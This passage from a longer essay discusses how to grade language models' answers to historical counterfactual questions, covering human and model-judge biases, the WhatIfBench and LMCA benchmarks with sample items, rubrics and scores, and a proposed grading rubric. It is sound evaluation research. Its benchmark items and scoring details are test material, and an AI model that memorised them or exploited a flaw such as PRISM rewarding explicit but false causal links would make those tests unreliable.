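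Practising calibration in one subject doesn't help people much in others either. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock puts the transfer "on the modest side" and advises training people on questions close to the ones they care about. For Sarajevo, the closest available questions are probably about recent diplomatic crises the model has not read about and simulated crises an evaluator can alter and replay. Overconfidence on both is a good reason to distrust the model's 90 per cent about 1916. If the model is well calibrated on both, its 90 per cent deserves more trust than an untested model's, but no test has shown how much more.

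## Biases of people and models who judge counterfactuals

Graders of a model's answers also make mistakes. A historian who thinks war in 1914 was inevitable may mark down a good argument that Europe could have avoided it. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) may do the same. Psychologists have studied such errors in experts for decades, but the evidence on models is more recent, and there is much less of it.

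### Experts who believe in laws of history

Some scholars explain events by a covering law, a generalisation that is supposed to hold for every case of a certain kind, such as "nuclear weapons prevent wars between the powers that own them". Near misses are a problem for anyone who believes this law, because it is weaker than it looks if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could easily have ended in nuclear war.

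Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics about close calls, counterfactuals in which history could easily have turned out very differently. Experts who were strongly committed to a covering law, or who preferred settled explanations, were more likely to reject close calls that threatened explanations they already accepted.

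An expert can reject a close call in three ways. For Sarajevo, the expert can say that the archduke was never likely to survive, that his survival would not have prevented war that summer, or that another crisis would soon have started the same war.

These studies are correlational, so they don't show that the believers were wrong. Perhaps some adopted their law because they had studied many crises and found that history was hard to change. Levy's argument that Germany would have fought anyway is a rejection of the third kind, and he supports it with evidence about what German leaders feared. A grader should therefore check whether a rejection gives evidence about the case or only repeats the law.

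### A stricter standard for unwelcome evidence

Tetlock's related work shows more directly that experts apply double standards. In a 1998 paper subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", he found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims threatened their view of the past, but accepted them when they excused their own failed forecasts. Someone who had predicted that the Soviet Union would survive could say, for instance, that the coup of August 1991 nearly saved it.

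*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes an experiment in which Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine that researchers in the Kremlin archives had found documents bearing on a disputed point in Soviet history. He varied which side the documents supported. The experts wanted more checks on the research when it contradicted their views. This double standard was stronger among "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, than among "foxes", who draw on many.

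Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Suppose an expert is 80 per cent sure of a theory, and archive research of this kind reaches the right conclusion 70 per cent of the time. If the research supports the theory, the probability that its conclusion is right is (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 90 per cent. If it contradicts the theory, the probability is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 37 per cent. The expert can reasonably have more confidence in the conclusion that supports the theory. But the research is 70 per cent reliable in both cases, so it should get the same mark for quality.

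That suggests testing graders by giving them the same reasoning with the conclusion reversed, which Tetlock calls a turnabout test. For Sarajevo, one version of an answer might cite a letter in which a general predicted that Germany would fight at the next crisis, and conclude that war was likely. The other version would cite an equally authoritative letter with the prediction that Germany would back down, and conclude that war was unlikely. Each grader sees only one version of each pair and marks how well the letter supports the conclusion. If the "war" versions average 3.9 out of 5 over 20 pairs and the "peace" versions average 3.1, the graders probably favour the "war" conclusion by about 0.8 of a point.

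Most of the effort goes into writing the pairs, because the writer must make the two versions equally strong and invent the letters. Some arguments can't be reversed. For example, Franz Joseph's age makes his death by 1916 more likely, and no honest rewording can change that. The test measures a grader's average lean, so it can't show whether any particular mark is unfair.

### Do model judges have political double standards?

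*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses a similar swap to test models' answers. The researchers describe the same international conflict twice with the countries exchanged, and a model judge scores the two responses for inconsistency. To check the judges, the researchers had them rescore some pairs with the countries' names hidden. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the judges were not relying much on which countries were involved.

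Models may lack some biases that affect people. *Judge AI* (2026) gave models legal cases from earlier experiments with human judges. Sympathy for a party, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the human judges but did not affect the models.

Models lean politically. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* asked 32 models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases, and none landed at the conservative end of the scale. But a political leaning doesn't imply a double standard, since a judge can apply the same liberal principle to every case. None of these studies tested whether a model judge marks historical counterfactuals more harshly when their conclusions conflict with its political leaning.

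Using graders with opposed views is the obvious safeguard against bias. For a question about the Sarajevo assassination, an evaluator could pair a historian who agrees with Lebow that the war depended on it with one who agrees with Levy that Germany would probably have fought anyway. A mark that both accept is hard to dismiss as partisan. This takes twice as much expert time and requires some way of settling disagreements. Averaging the two marks is quick, but the average can still be unfair if both marks are.

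Models with opposing political leanings are cheaper judges than people, but their judgments may not differ enough. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three model judges from different points on the political spectrum it had observed among models. The judges still agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.84 to 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On average, they scored a deliberately balanced response 15.5 towards the left, a clearly left-wing response 50.1 towards the left, and a clearly right-wing response 62.3 towards the right. If the balanced response really was balanced, the three judges shared an error that comparing their scores could not reveal.

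### Why detailed alternatives gain probability

Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments in which experts thought harder about alternatives. In one, experts on the missile crisis judged how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent ending were at successive points in the crisis. The two probabilities added up to only slightly more than 1 when the experts treated violent endings as one category, but the total was well above 1 when they judged six kinds of violent ending separately.

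Invented figures show how this can happen:

| Ending | Violent endings as one category | Violent endings split into six |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 76% | 76% |
| More violent | 24% | 6 × 8% = 48% |
| Total | 100% | 124% |

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this pattern with support theory. On their account, people judge how likely something is by how much evidence its description brings to mind. "A more violent ending" brings little to mind, while "a Soviet submarine fires a nuclear torpedo" suggests a specific chain of events. Small errors also add up. If an expert gives each of the six endings 8 per cent instead of 4, the total is 24 points too high.

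The excess could mean that the experts overrated the six endings, or that they underrated the single category because they had forgotten some of the ways a war could start. Tetlock and Lebow saw a benefit in imagining particular scenarios, because it led many experts to take alternatives more seriously than they expected. They also saw a danger that the more effort experts put in, the more likely they were to give too many scenarios too much probability. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. An evaluator who hires open-minded graders to avoid double standards may therefore get more inflated probabilities.

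A grader may think an answer that describes six vivid routes to war in 1915 justifies a higher probability of war than one that says only "another crisis", even if neither gives evidence about how likely any route was.

The evidence on models is mixed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two models, in separate questions, whether each of three labels applied to an item. Exactly one label did, so the three probabilities should have added up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items, the same pattern found in people. Qwen3.8-27B's added up to only 0.71.

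*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found almost no inflation on problems with three exclusive options that covered every possibility. When models judged each option in a separate query, the totals averaged 100.3 per cent. In a related test, models read 20 character sketches and judged the probability of an unlikely fact about the person, both alone and together with a fact that fit the sketch. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, broke the conjunction rule by rating the pair 13 and 10 points higher on average than the unlikely fact alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no clear inflation. None of these experiments split a historical outcome into detailed scenarios, as Tetlock and Lebow did.

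A simple safeguard is to ask for the probability of an outcome and of its opposite in separate sessions. If a model gives 60 per cent for a general war by the end of 1916 and 55 per cent for no such war, the total is 115 per cent, so at least one estimate is too high. This check doubles the number of questions and often misses inflated estimates. Support theory predicts that people's probabilities for two opposites will add up to about 1 even when their probabilities for finer divisions don't. Jev's probabilities followed much the same pattern, with an average error of 0.064 for two opposites and 0.141 for three labels.

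An evaluator should therefore also ask about the parts. Dividing each probability by their total makes them add up to 100 per cent, and in Jhang's three-option experiment this cut the average error of separate estimates from 8.4 to 7.0 percentage points. In the missile crisis example, it puts the probability of a violent ending at 48 / 124, or 39 per cent. But that figure depends on how finely the evaluator divides the endings. Twelve kinds of violent ending at 6 per cent each would give 72 / 148, or 49 per cent. It is safer to report the range from the undivided estimate of 24 per cent to the rescaled 39 per cent than to treat either as correct.

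### Knowing how history turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won said it had been about 57 per cent likely.

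Tetlock said in his 2015 class that E. H. Carr's approach to history, working out why events had to unfold as they did, was "almost a prescription for hindsight bias". A grader with this bias will find the path to war in 1914 obvious. To that grader, an answer that puts the chance of war without the assassination at 25 per cent will look naive, and one that puts it at 80 per cent will look well informed, whatever the reasoning behind them.

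Some adjustment for what happened is justified. The crisis of July 1914 shows how ready governments were to fight, and counting it as one more case raises the base rate for a general war from 17 to at most 29 per cent, as calculated earlier. A grader who raises the estimate from 17 to 70 per cent just because war came claims far more than one case can support.

People also judge decisions by their results. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated an old experiment about a doctor who decides to operate on a man with heart disease. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the successful operation was described as riskier, with a death rate of 8 per cent instead of 2.

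### Hindsight in language models

Jhang tested models on 90 everyday situations. Each model first estimated how likely an outcome was. In separate sessions, Jhang told the model that the outcome had happened and asked how likely it would have seemed beforehand, sometimes with an instruction to set the outcome aside. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates rose or fell. The last column adds two differences that Jhang reports separately.

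| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | Not told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

With the instruction, no model showed hindsight bias on average, and most overcorrected slightly. The huge shifts without it may be partly due to how the models interpreted the question. When told the outcome and asked the original question again without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol always answered 100 per cent, while Sonnet's answers averaged 75 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been reporting the outcome, which is a different mistake from overestimating how predictable it was.

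This result is reassuring only when the outcome appears in the prompt. A model judge has learned about the First World War in training, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found that the effect of this kind of knowledge is much harder to remove. They gave nine models forecasting questions, some resolved before the models' training ended and some after. The models did better on the earlier questions, whose answers they had probably seen. Telling them to use only what was known before January 2023 removed just 48 per cent of that advantage overall, and 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics.

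On the same questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose training ended sooner, so the earlier questions were not simply easier. Readers also couldn't detect the leak from the models' reasoning. In reasoning models, 98.8 per cent of the written reasoning contained no mention of later events, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others. An evaluator therefore can't rule out hindsight in a model judge by checking that its explanation never mentions August 1914.

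Hiding information from a model works better than telling the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore those details moved its answers further from the ones it gave when the details were absent. Asking what it would have decided had it not known the details moved its answers further still. Sending the question to a fresh copy of the model with the details removed avoids the problem.

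An evaluator can't remove the First World War from a model's memory this way, but it can hide the answer's conclusion from the judge. The judge can grade the reasons with the final probability deleted, then see the number and decide whether it fits them. This takes two passes, and a strongly worded argument will often reveal its conclusion anyway.

The other safeguard is to fix the rubric before reading any answers, so that graders can't adjust the criteria to favour the outcome they know. The closest evidence is in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). Eleven models reviewed a task in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools, and wrote a lesson for the next attempt. Sometimes the more reliable tool had failed by chance. A fresh session that read a lesson written after such a failure chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when it read something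 irrelevant. Models are usually given different instructions for writing lessons after successes and after failures. Using the same instruction for both, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, cut that rate to 3.1 per cent. Nakayashiki made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much the common instruction contributed.

However, a fixed rubric may leave out a good argument that its author did not foresee. Suppose the rubric gives credit only for evidence about governments, and an answer makes a strong case from the state of the Russian railways. The evaluator can amend the rubric, but must then regrade the answers already marked under the old version.

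### Lustick's case for simulation

The political scientist Ian Lustick traces a change in Tetlock's outlook through five works written over a decade. Tetlock began by trying to make counterfactual arguments more rigorous, as in his book with Belkin, which set out the six criteria. Later he doubted that experts could apply such standards fairly. Experts did not revise their beliefs as the rules of probability require, because of hindsight bias, reluctance to change their minds, and a habit of explaining people's behaviour more by character than by circumstances.

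Lustick argues that learning from history is hard both because history runs only once and because people are biased, and that computer simulation can help with both problems. A researcher writes rules for how states behave, runs the program many times with and without a change, and counts the outcomes. To use invented figures, if general war followed in 300 of 1,000 runs in which the archduke survived and in 500 of 1,000 in which he died, the assassination would have raised the probability of war by 20 percentage points in that simulated world. Tetlock had considered this approach promising in theory but impractical, and Lustick thinks he was wrong to set it aside.

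Simulation removes the inflated probabilities that come from detailed scenarios. Whether the researcher sorts the 1,000 runs into six kinds of ending or sixty, the shares still add up to 100 per cent. It does less to prevent hindsight bias, because the person who writes the rules knows that war came in 1914 and may adjust them until the program produces it. Double standards can also return, because someone who believes in a covering law can build it into the program. Other researchers can at least read the rules, change one and run the program again, which they can't do with an expert's intuition. A grader should treat a simulation's estimate of 30 per cent like any other answer and ask what evidence supports each rule.

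## What two existing benchmarks measure: WhatIfBench and LMCA

Two published benchmarks grade reasoning about questions that have no answer key. WhatIfBench scores AI models' own answers to counterfactual questions. LMCA tests how well models judge objections to arguments, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety.

### The questions in WhatIfBench

Wang and colleagues, who found the premise drift described earlier, released WhatIfBench in August 2026. They collected 611 "what if" questions from public sites, including Quora and the AlternateHistory forum, and rejected any that did not state a change, could be answered by looking up a fact, or were too vague to grade. About 90 questions passed unchanged and about 130 passed after rewriting, for a total of 220. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 history and society, and 28 both.

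Each question has its own rubric, which lists what a good answer should cover without naming a correct conclusion. For "What If Female US Combat Pilots in WWII?", the rubric has five criteria:

- a believable reason why the United States came to accept women as combat pilots
- how the armed forces would have recruited, trained and assigned them
- the effect on the war
- the effects on American politics and society afterwards
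- consistency, suitable caution and comparison with similar cases, such as the Soviet Union's women pilots

### How PRISM scores an answer

The scoring method, PRISM, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the first three of its four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 splits the answer into short claims and maps how they relate. Relations labelled cause, condition, result or consequence count as causal links.
2. It takes each causal link in turn and decides, yes or no, whether the answer explicitly states that link in that direction. Its instructions make "no" the default.
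3. It scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion in the question's rubric.
4. A program turns these judgements into two scores and averages them.

For an answer graded on n criteria, with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formulas are:

link score = causal links the answer states / all causal links found (0 if there are none)

rubric score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / 10n

final score = (link score + rubric score) / 2

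Wang and colleagues call the first two scores the Process Metric and the Rubric Metric, and report all three out of 100. One model's answer about the women pilots got 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, so its rubric score was 25 out of 50, or 50 out of 100. If the answer had explicitly stated 12 of 20 causal links, its link score would have been 60 and its final score 55.

The 3 was for failing to explain how the United States came to accept women as combat pilots. That seems harsh, because the change was already a premise of the question, and the prompt's only instruction was to answer "carefully and directly". An evaluator who wants that explanation should ask for it in the question. Without this criterion, the rubric score would have been 22/40, or 55.

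The judge's instructions also limit the average rubric score of an answer with certain faults:

| Fault | Highest average out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Does not address the exact premise | 4 |
| Mostly generic background or summary | 5 |
| Gives conclusions without mechanisms | 6 |
| Serious contradiction, premise drift or major factual error | 6 |
| Misses one major part of the rubric | 7 |
| Overconfident about speculative outcomes | 8 |

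These caps appear in the prompt but not in the formula, so they work only if the judge applies them. The cap for overconfidence is the mildest, and it probably makes little difference in practice, since even the best model's rubric scores average only 63 out of 100. Truthfulness includes claiming no more than the evidence supports, so an evaluator who cares about it would want a lower cap.

### Results

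GPT-5.5 came first with a final score of 64.62, and Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 59.11:

| Model | Link score, science | Link score, humanities | Link score, all | Rubric score, all | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.77 | 57.38 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.13 | 57.72 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.37 | 52.28 | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.43 | 49.53 | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
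| Qwen3-Max | 64.92 | 49.42 | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.72 | 49.63 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

Four smaller models scored between 40.80 and 44.36. The paper's November 2026 revision has no results for newer leading models.

Every model had a lower link score on humanities questions than on science questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that models struggle with how institutions, rival actors and past decisions shape events. When they gave GPT-5.5 CausalCoT, a prompt designed for causal reasoning, its link score rose from 57.38 to 68.32 on humanities questions and fell from 72.77 to 63.98 on science questions. The prompt didn't teach the model any history, so at least part of the original gap must come from how explicitly GPT-5.5 spelled out its links.

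The researchers also sorted the faults in weak answers, those with a final score below 60. Missing or unsupported causal links were the most common fault for every model, appearing in 49 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60 to 70 per cent of the other models'. Premise drift appeared in 14.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30 to 39 per cent of the others'. These labels come from PRISM's own scores and the judge's explanations, so they are not independent evidence that PRISM's fault-finding is accurate.

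### How reliable are the scores?

Human graders also scored some of the answers. PRISM's final scores correlated with theirs at 0.833, compared with 0.937 between two humans. On a typical answer, PRISM differed from a human by 5.9 points, and two humans differed by 3.7. That 5.9-point difference is larger than the score gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But random errors mostly cancel out over 220 answers, so PRISM can rank models more reliably than it can grade a single answer.

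Three further tests checked for simple weaknesses:

- **Paraphrase.** Answers that only restated the question got a final score of 6.04. The lowest possible score is 5, because every criterion earns at least 1 out of 10.
- **Length.** GPT-5.5 scored 64.62 normally, 65.21 when asked for longer answers and 65.58 when asked for shorter ones, so padding did not help.
- **A second judge.** Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order as GPT-5.4. Its final scores differed by 0.63 points on average and by 1.57 at most.

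The agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used the same prompts and different models often make the same mistakes. The ranking also follows general ability closely. Its rank correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, is 0.94, so two judges could produce that order even if neither was good at assessing counterfactuals.

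### A false link can earn full marks

The link score measures whether an answer states a causal link, not whether the link is true. For example, this invented answer to the Sarajevo question gets a link score of 100 because all three of its links are explicit: "Because both shots missed, Russia stopped expanding its army. Because Russia's army stopped growing, Germany's generals no longer feared it. As a result, Germany had no reason to fight." But the first link is baseless, since two missed shots in Sarajevo would not have ended Russian rearmament.

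A second answer might read: "Germany's generals expected the Russian army to overtake theirs by 1917. They would have fought before then." Its reasoning has much better support, but the reader has to infer that the second sentence follows from the first. The judge's instructions are to reject links that depend on inference, so this answer gets a link score of 0.

The rubric score corrects this only in part. If the judge spots the error about Russia and applies the cap of 6, the first answer can still get a final score of (100 + 60) / 2 = 80, well above GPT-5.5's average. The second answer would get 30 with the same rubric score.

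Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link score does not establish what would really have caused what. They list the plausibility of the mechanism among the checks, but the judge prompt they publish doesn't include it. A low link score doesn't show that an answer's causal claims are false, either. When people audited the causal relations that GPT-5.4 had extracted, they accepted 93 to 95 per cent of them, while the strict yes-or-no step credited only 54 to 66 per cent on average. A human reader would probably find many of the rejected links in the text easily.

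An evaluator can keep the first step, which makes a long answer easier to inspect, and add a second yes-or-no question about whether evidence outside the answer supports each link. In the first invented answer, the link from the missed shots to Russia's army would fail this second test.

### LMCA grades objections instead of conclusions

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is based on the idea that people can often agree on how good an argument is when they cannot agree on its conclusion. Nobody has an answer key for utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but graders can assess how much an objection weakens it. One objection is that the theory fails when the total wellbeing is infinite. That objection is serious for someone who defends utilitarianism in every possible situation, and nearly irrelevant to someone who defends it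 only for finite cases.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, describe an early version of the dataset with 442 positions, 951 critiques of those positions and 1,458 expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that by August 2026 it had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The two versions are easy to confuse because the old number of ratings is almost the same as the new number of critiques. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of critiques.

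Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it means |
| Dead weight | The share that adds nothing to the argument (lower is better) |
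| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | Its quality, all things considered |

Strength multiplied by centrality gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose an answer about 1914 gives a Balkan crisis and a colonial quarrel each an independent 50 per cent chance of starting a general war. The chance of at least one such war is then 75 per cent. Completely refuting the claim about the colonial quarrel would cut that to 50 per cent, a fall of one third, so a critique of that claim has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of the colonial quarrel starting a war, its strength is 1/2. The product is 1/6, which matches the fall in the overall chance from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

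The experts often disagreed about how to divide credit between the two. One reader might think a critique was trying to prove a minor point and fully succeeded, while another might think the same critique was trying to prove a major point and failed. The benchmark therefore scores models using only the product.

### The is/ought example

Philosophers have long debated whether a conclusion about what someone morally ought to do can follow from purely factual premises. One position in LMCA is that it can. Its example, which uses characters from P. G. Wodehouse, has two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

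One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a report of a moral belief is a factual statement. All three experts gave this critique an overall rating between 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise is itself a moral claim, because saying that all her beliefs are true, including her moral ones, means that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

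Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9 overall. It noted that the premise describes a belief, but then decided that the moral content of the belief made the premise moral too. The 2025 paper has two ways to measure such an error. One is a weighted loss, where each Δ is the size of the gap between the model's rating and the expert's:

loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(strength × centrality) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

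If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the loss uses only the overall and clarity ratings, weighted equally, because the other ratings mean little when a critique is unclear. In the is/ought case, the critique was clear. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave it 0 for overall quality, strength and correctness, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Both gave it 1 for centrality, and they agreed on everything else. The loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

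The other measure scores only how a model ranks critiques of the same position. If the model puts two critiques in the wrong order, the loss is the difference between the expert's overall ratings of them. A tie gives half that loss, and the right order gives none. Cooper rated the bad critique 0 and the good one 1, so a model that rated them 0.9 and 0.95 would have zero loss despite greatly overrating the bad critique.

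The current LMCA score has a similar limitation, because a model can score well even if it rates every argument too highly. Epoch AI explains that the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, so adding 0.2 to every rating would not change it. An evaluator who needs the ratings themselves to be accurate should also check the average gap between the model's ratings and the experts'.

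### How far do the experts agree?

Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques in the 2025 version. Oesterheld's ratings had an average weighted loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time.

In a separate test, four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. They were supposed to change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and many had arisen because raters read a text differently. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique whose conclusion they disputed.

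Three large disagreements remained, including one about freedom. The position was that only active interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. The critique was that this position oddly counts someone as unfree to walk if the government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters put the critique's strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. People who don't share the intuition behind it will find it weak. Many philosophical arguments depend on intuitions in this way, so rating arguments reduces the influence of graders' own views but doesn't remove it.

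Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and many have no second rating. A high LMCA score therefore largely reflects agreement with one careful researcher.

### Weak critiques that impress a model

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 follow-up, shows that a model can give high ratings to bad critiques. Before any extra training, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B gave 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or less, compared with 10 per cent of the human-written critiques the expert had rated that low. Fluent, confident prose may explain the higher figure, but the dataset's designers had also picked some model-written critiques because earlier judges overrated them.

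After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model scored none of these bad critiques 0.9 or higher. The training also closed about half the gap in ranking errors between the model and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised phrases. A few hundred ratings can evidently make a model a much better judge, at least of the kind of argument it was trained on.

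### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. These are ACCoRD, the consistency test described earlier, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. LMCA counts for 60 per cent of the index and the other two tests count for 20 per cent each. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing.

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The realistic maximum is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100), because expert ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on LMCA. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely expects LMCA scores to start levelling off around August 2027. DTBench already has little room left for improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of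 its questions correctly. The team adds new models to its website as companies release them, so 73.6 may no longer be the highest score.

### Comparison with the six historical criteria

Neither team designed its benchmark around Tetlock and Belkin's list, but parts of each overlap with it:

| Criterion | WhatIfBench | LMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Partly: vague links fail, but questions may lack dates and outcomes | Yes, for critiques |
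| Cotenability | Partly: a cap for serious contradictions | Only if a critique points out the conflict |
| Minimal rewrite | In some rubrics, as with the women pilots | No |
| Consistency with theory | Partly: rubrics cover the constraints of each field | Partly: through correctness and strength |
| Consistency with statistics | No general check | No general check |
| Projectability | Some rubrics reward comparison with similar cases | Only if a critique offers a counterexample |

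The largest gaps concern statistics and projectability. An answer that puts the chance of a general war at 60 per cent loses no points on WhatIfBench for ignoring how rarely earlier crises led to one. The rubric for the question about women pilots gives credit for mentioning Soviet women pilots. But testing a principle on a similar case is harder than mentioning the case, because it requires working out what the principle predicts for the Soviet Union and then checking whether that happened.

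LMCA's method could fill some of these gaps if an evaluator treats the model's answer as the position and collects objections to it. One objection to the 60 per cent estimate is that Germany's generals feared Russia in 1912 too, and no general war followed. A grader could rate how central this objection is and how much it weakens the case for war. The method would depend on people thinking of good objections. The 2025 paper also does not list history among LMCA's main subjects, so nobody knows whether experts would agree as much when grading historical arguments.

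Both benchmarks also leave out calibration. WhatIfBench does not require a probability, so an answer that says war "would probably have come" can score as well as one that gives a numerical probability and defends it. LMCA's ratings range from 0 to 1, but they measure the quality of a critique, not the chance of an event.

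## Writing a rubric and grading one answer from start to finish

An evaluator can combine all these checks in one rubric. The rubric below is adapted from published criteria, mainly those of Tetlock and Belkin and of Lebow. Nobody has validated it, so its scores show how such grading works but are not evidence about any model. A basic test of a rubric is to damage an answer on purpose and see whether its score falls, as *RubricRobustness* does with other rubrics.

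### The eight criteria

Each criterion is worth 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Criterion | Low (0) | Middle (1) | High (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the premise | The conclusion depends on something the premise removed | Only a side remark does, or the answer discards a fact the premise left alone | Keeps to the premise |
| Size of the rewrite | Adds a large change the question does not need | Adds a small one | Adds none |
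| Factual accuracy | A claim the conclusion depends on is false | Only a side claim is false | All checkable claims are true |
| Fit between assumptions | Assumptions the conclusion depends on conflict | Only side assumptions conflict | No conflict found |
| Support from laws and base rates | The main principle has no support elsewhere, or the answer treats a tendency as a law | Some support, but no comparable cases, or too little reason for departing from their record | The claims match their support, and comparable cases back the estimate |
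| Completeness of the causal steps | Jumps from premise to outcome | Leaves out a needed step | States every needed step |
| Coherence and informativeness of probabilities | No probability, contradictory ones, or 0 or 100 per cent for an uncertain event | Coherent but vague, or with no explanation of the number | Coherent and specific, and shows how the answer reached the number |
| Treatment of rival outcomes | Ignores serious rivals | Mentions one but not how it affects the estimate | Explains one and how it would change the estimate |

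The first six criteria measure truthfulness and give up to 12 points. The last two measure how well the answer handles uncertainty and give up to 4.

Several rows depend on whether the conclusion needs the faulty part. The grader can test this by deleting that part and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest.

The eight criteria stay the same for every historical question, but each question also needs its own fact sheet. The sheet combines the two lists used to catch premise drift with the relevant facts that historians accept. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) built a reusable rubric for medical answers because a good rubric for a specialist field usually takes a lot of expert time.

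### Levels, caps and totals

Three levels are a compromise. A ten-point scale could separate more answers, but two graders might easily give 6 and 8 for the same reasons. For health questions, Google Research went further and turned multi-point scales into yes-or-no items. A grader can do much the same here by asking two yes-or-no questions for each row. For factual accuracy, the grader first asks whether a claim the conclusion depends on is false. If so, the score is 0. If not, the grader asks whether any other checkable claim is false, and gives 1 if one is and 2 if none are.

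The grader checks each factual claim separately but gives one score for the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes four checkable claims, and the only false one is the one its conclusion depends on. If the score were the percentage of claims that are true, the answer would get 75. Adding 16 true but irrelevant claims would raise that to 95 (19 out of 20), even though the conclusion would still depend on a false claim. But a score based only on an overall impression wouldn't show which claim failed. *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns against relying on impressions in medicine, where non-experts easily miss errors, and recommends explicit requirements that graders can verify.

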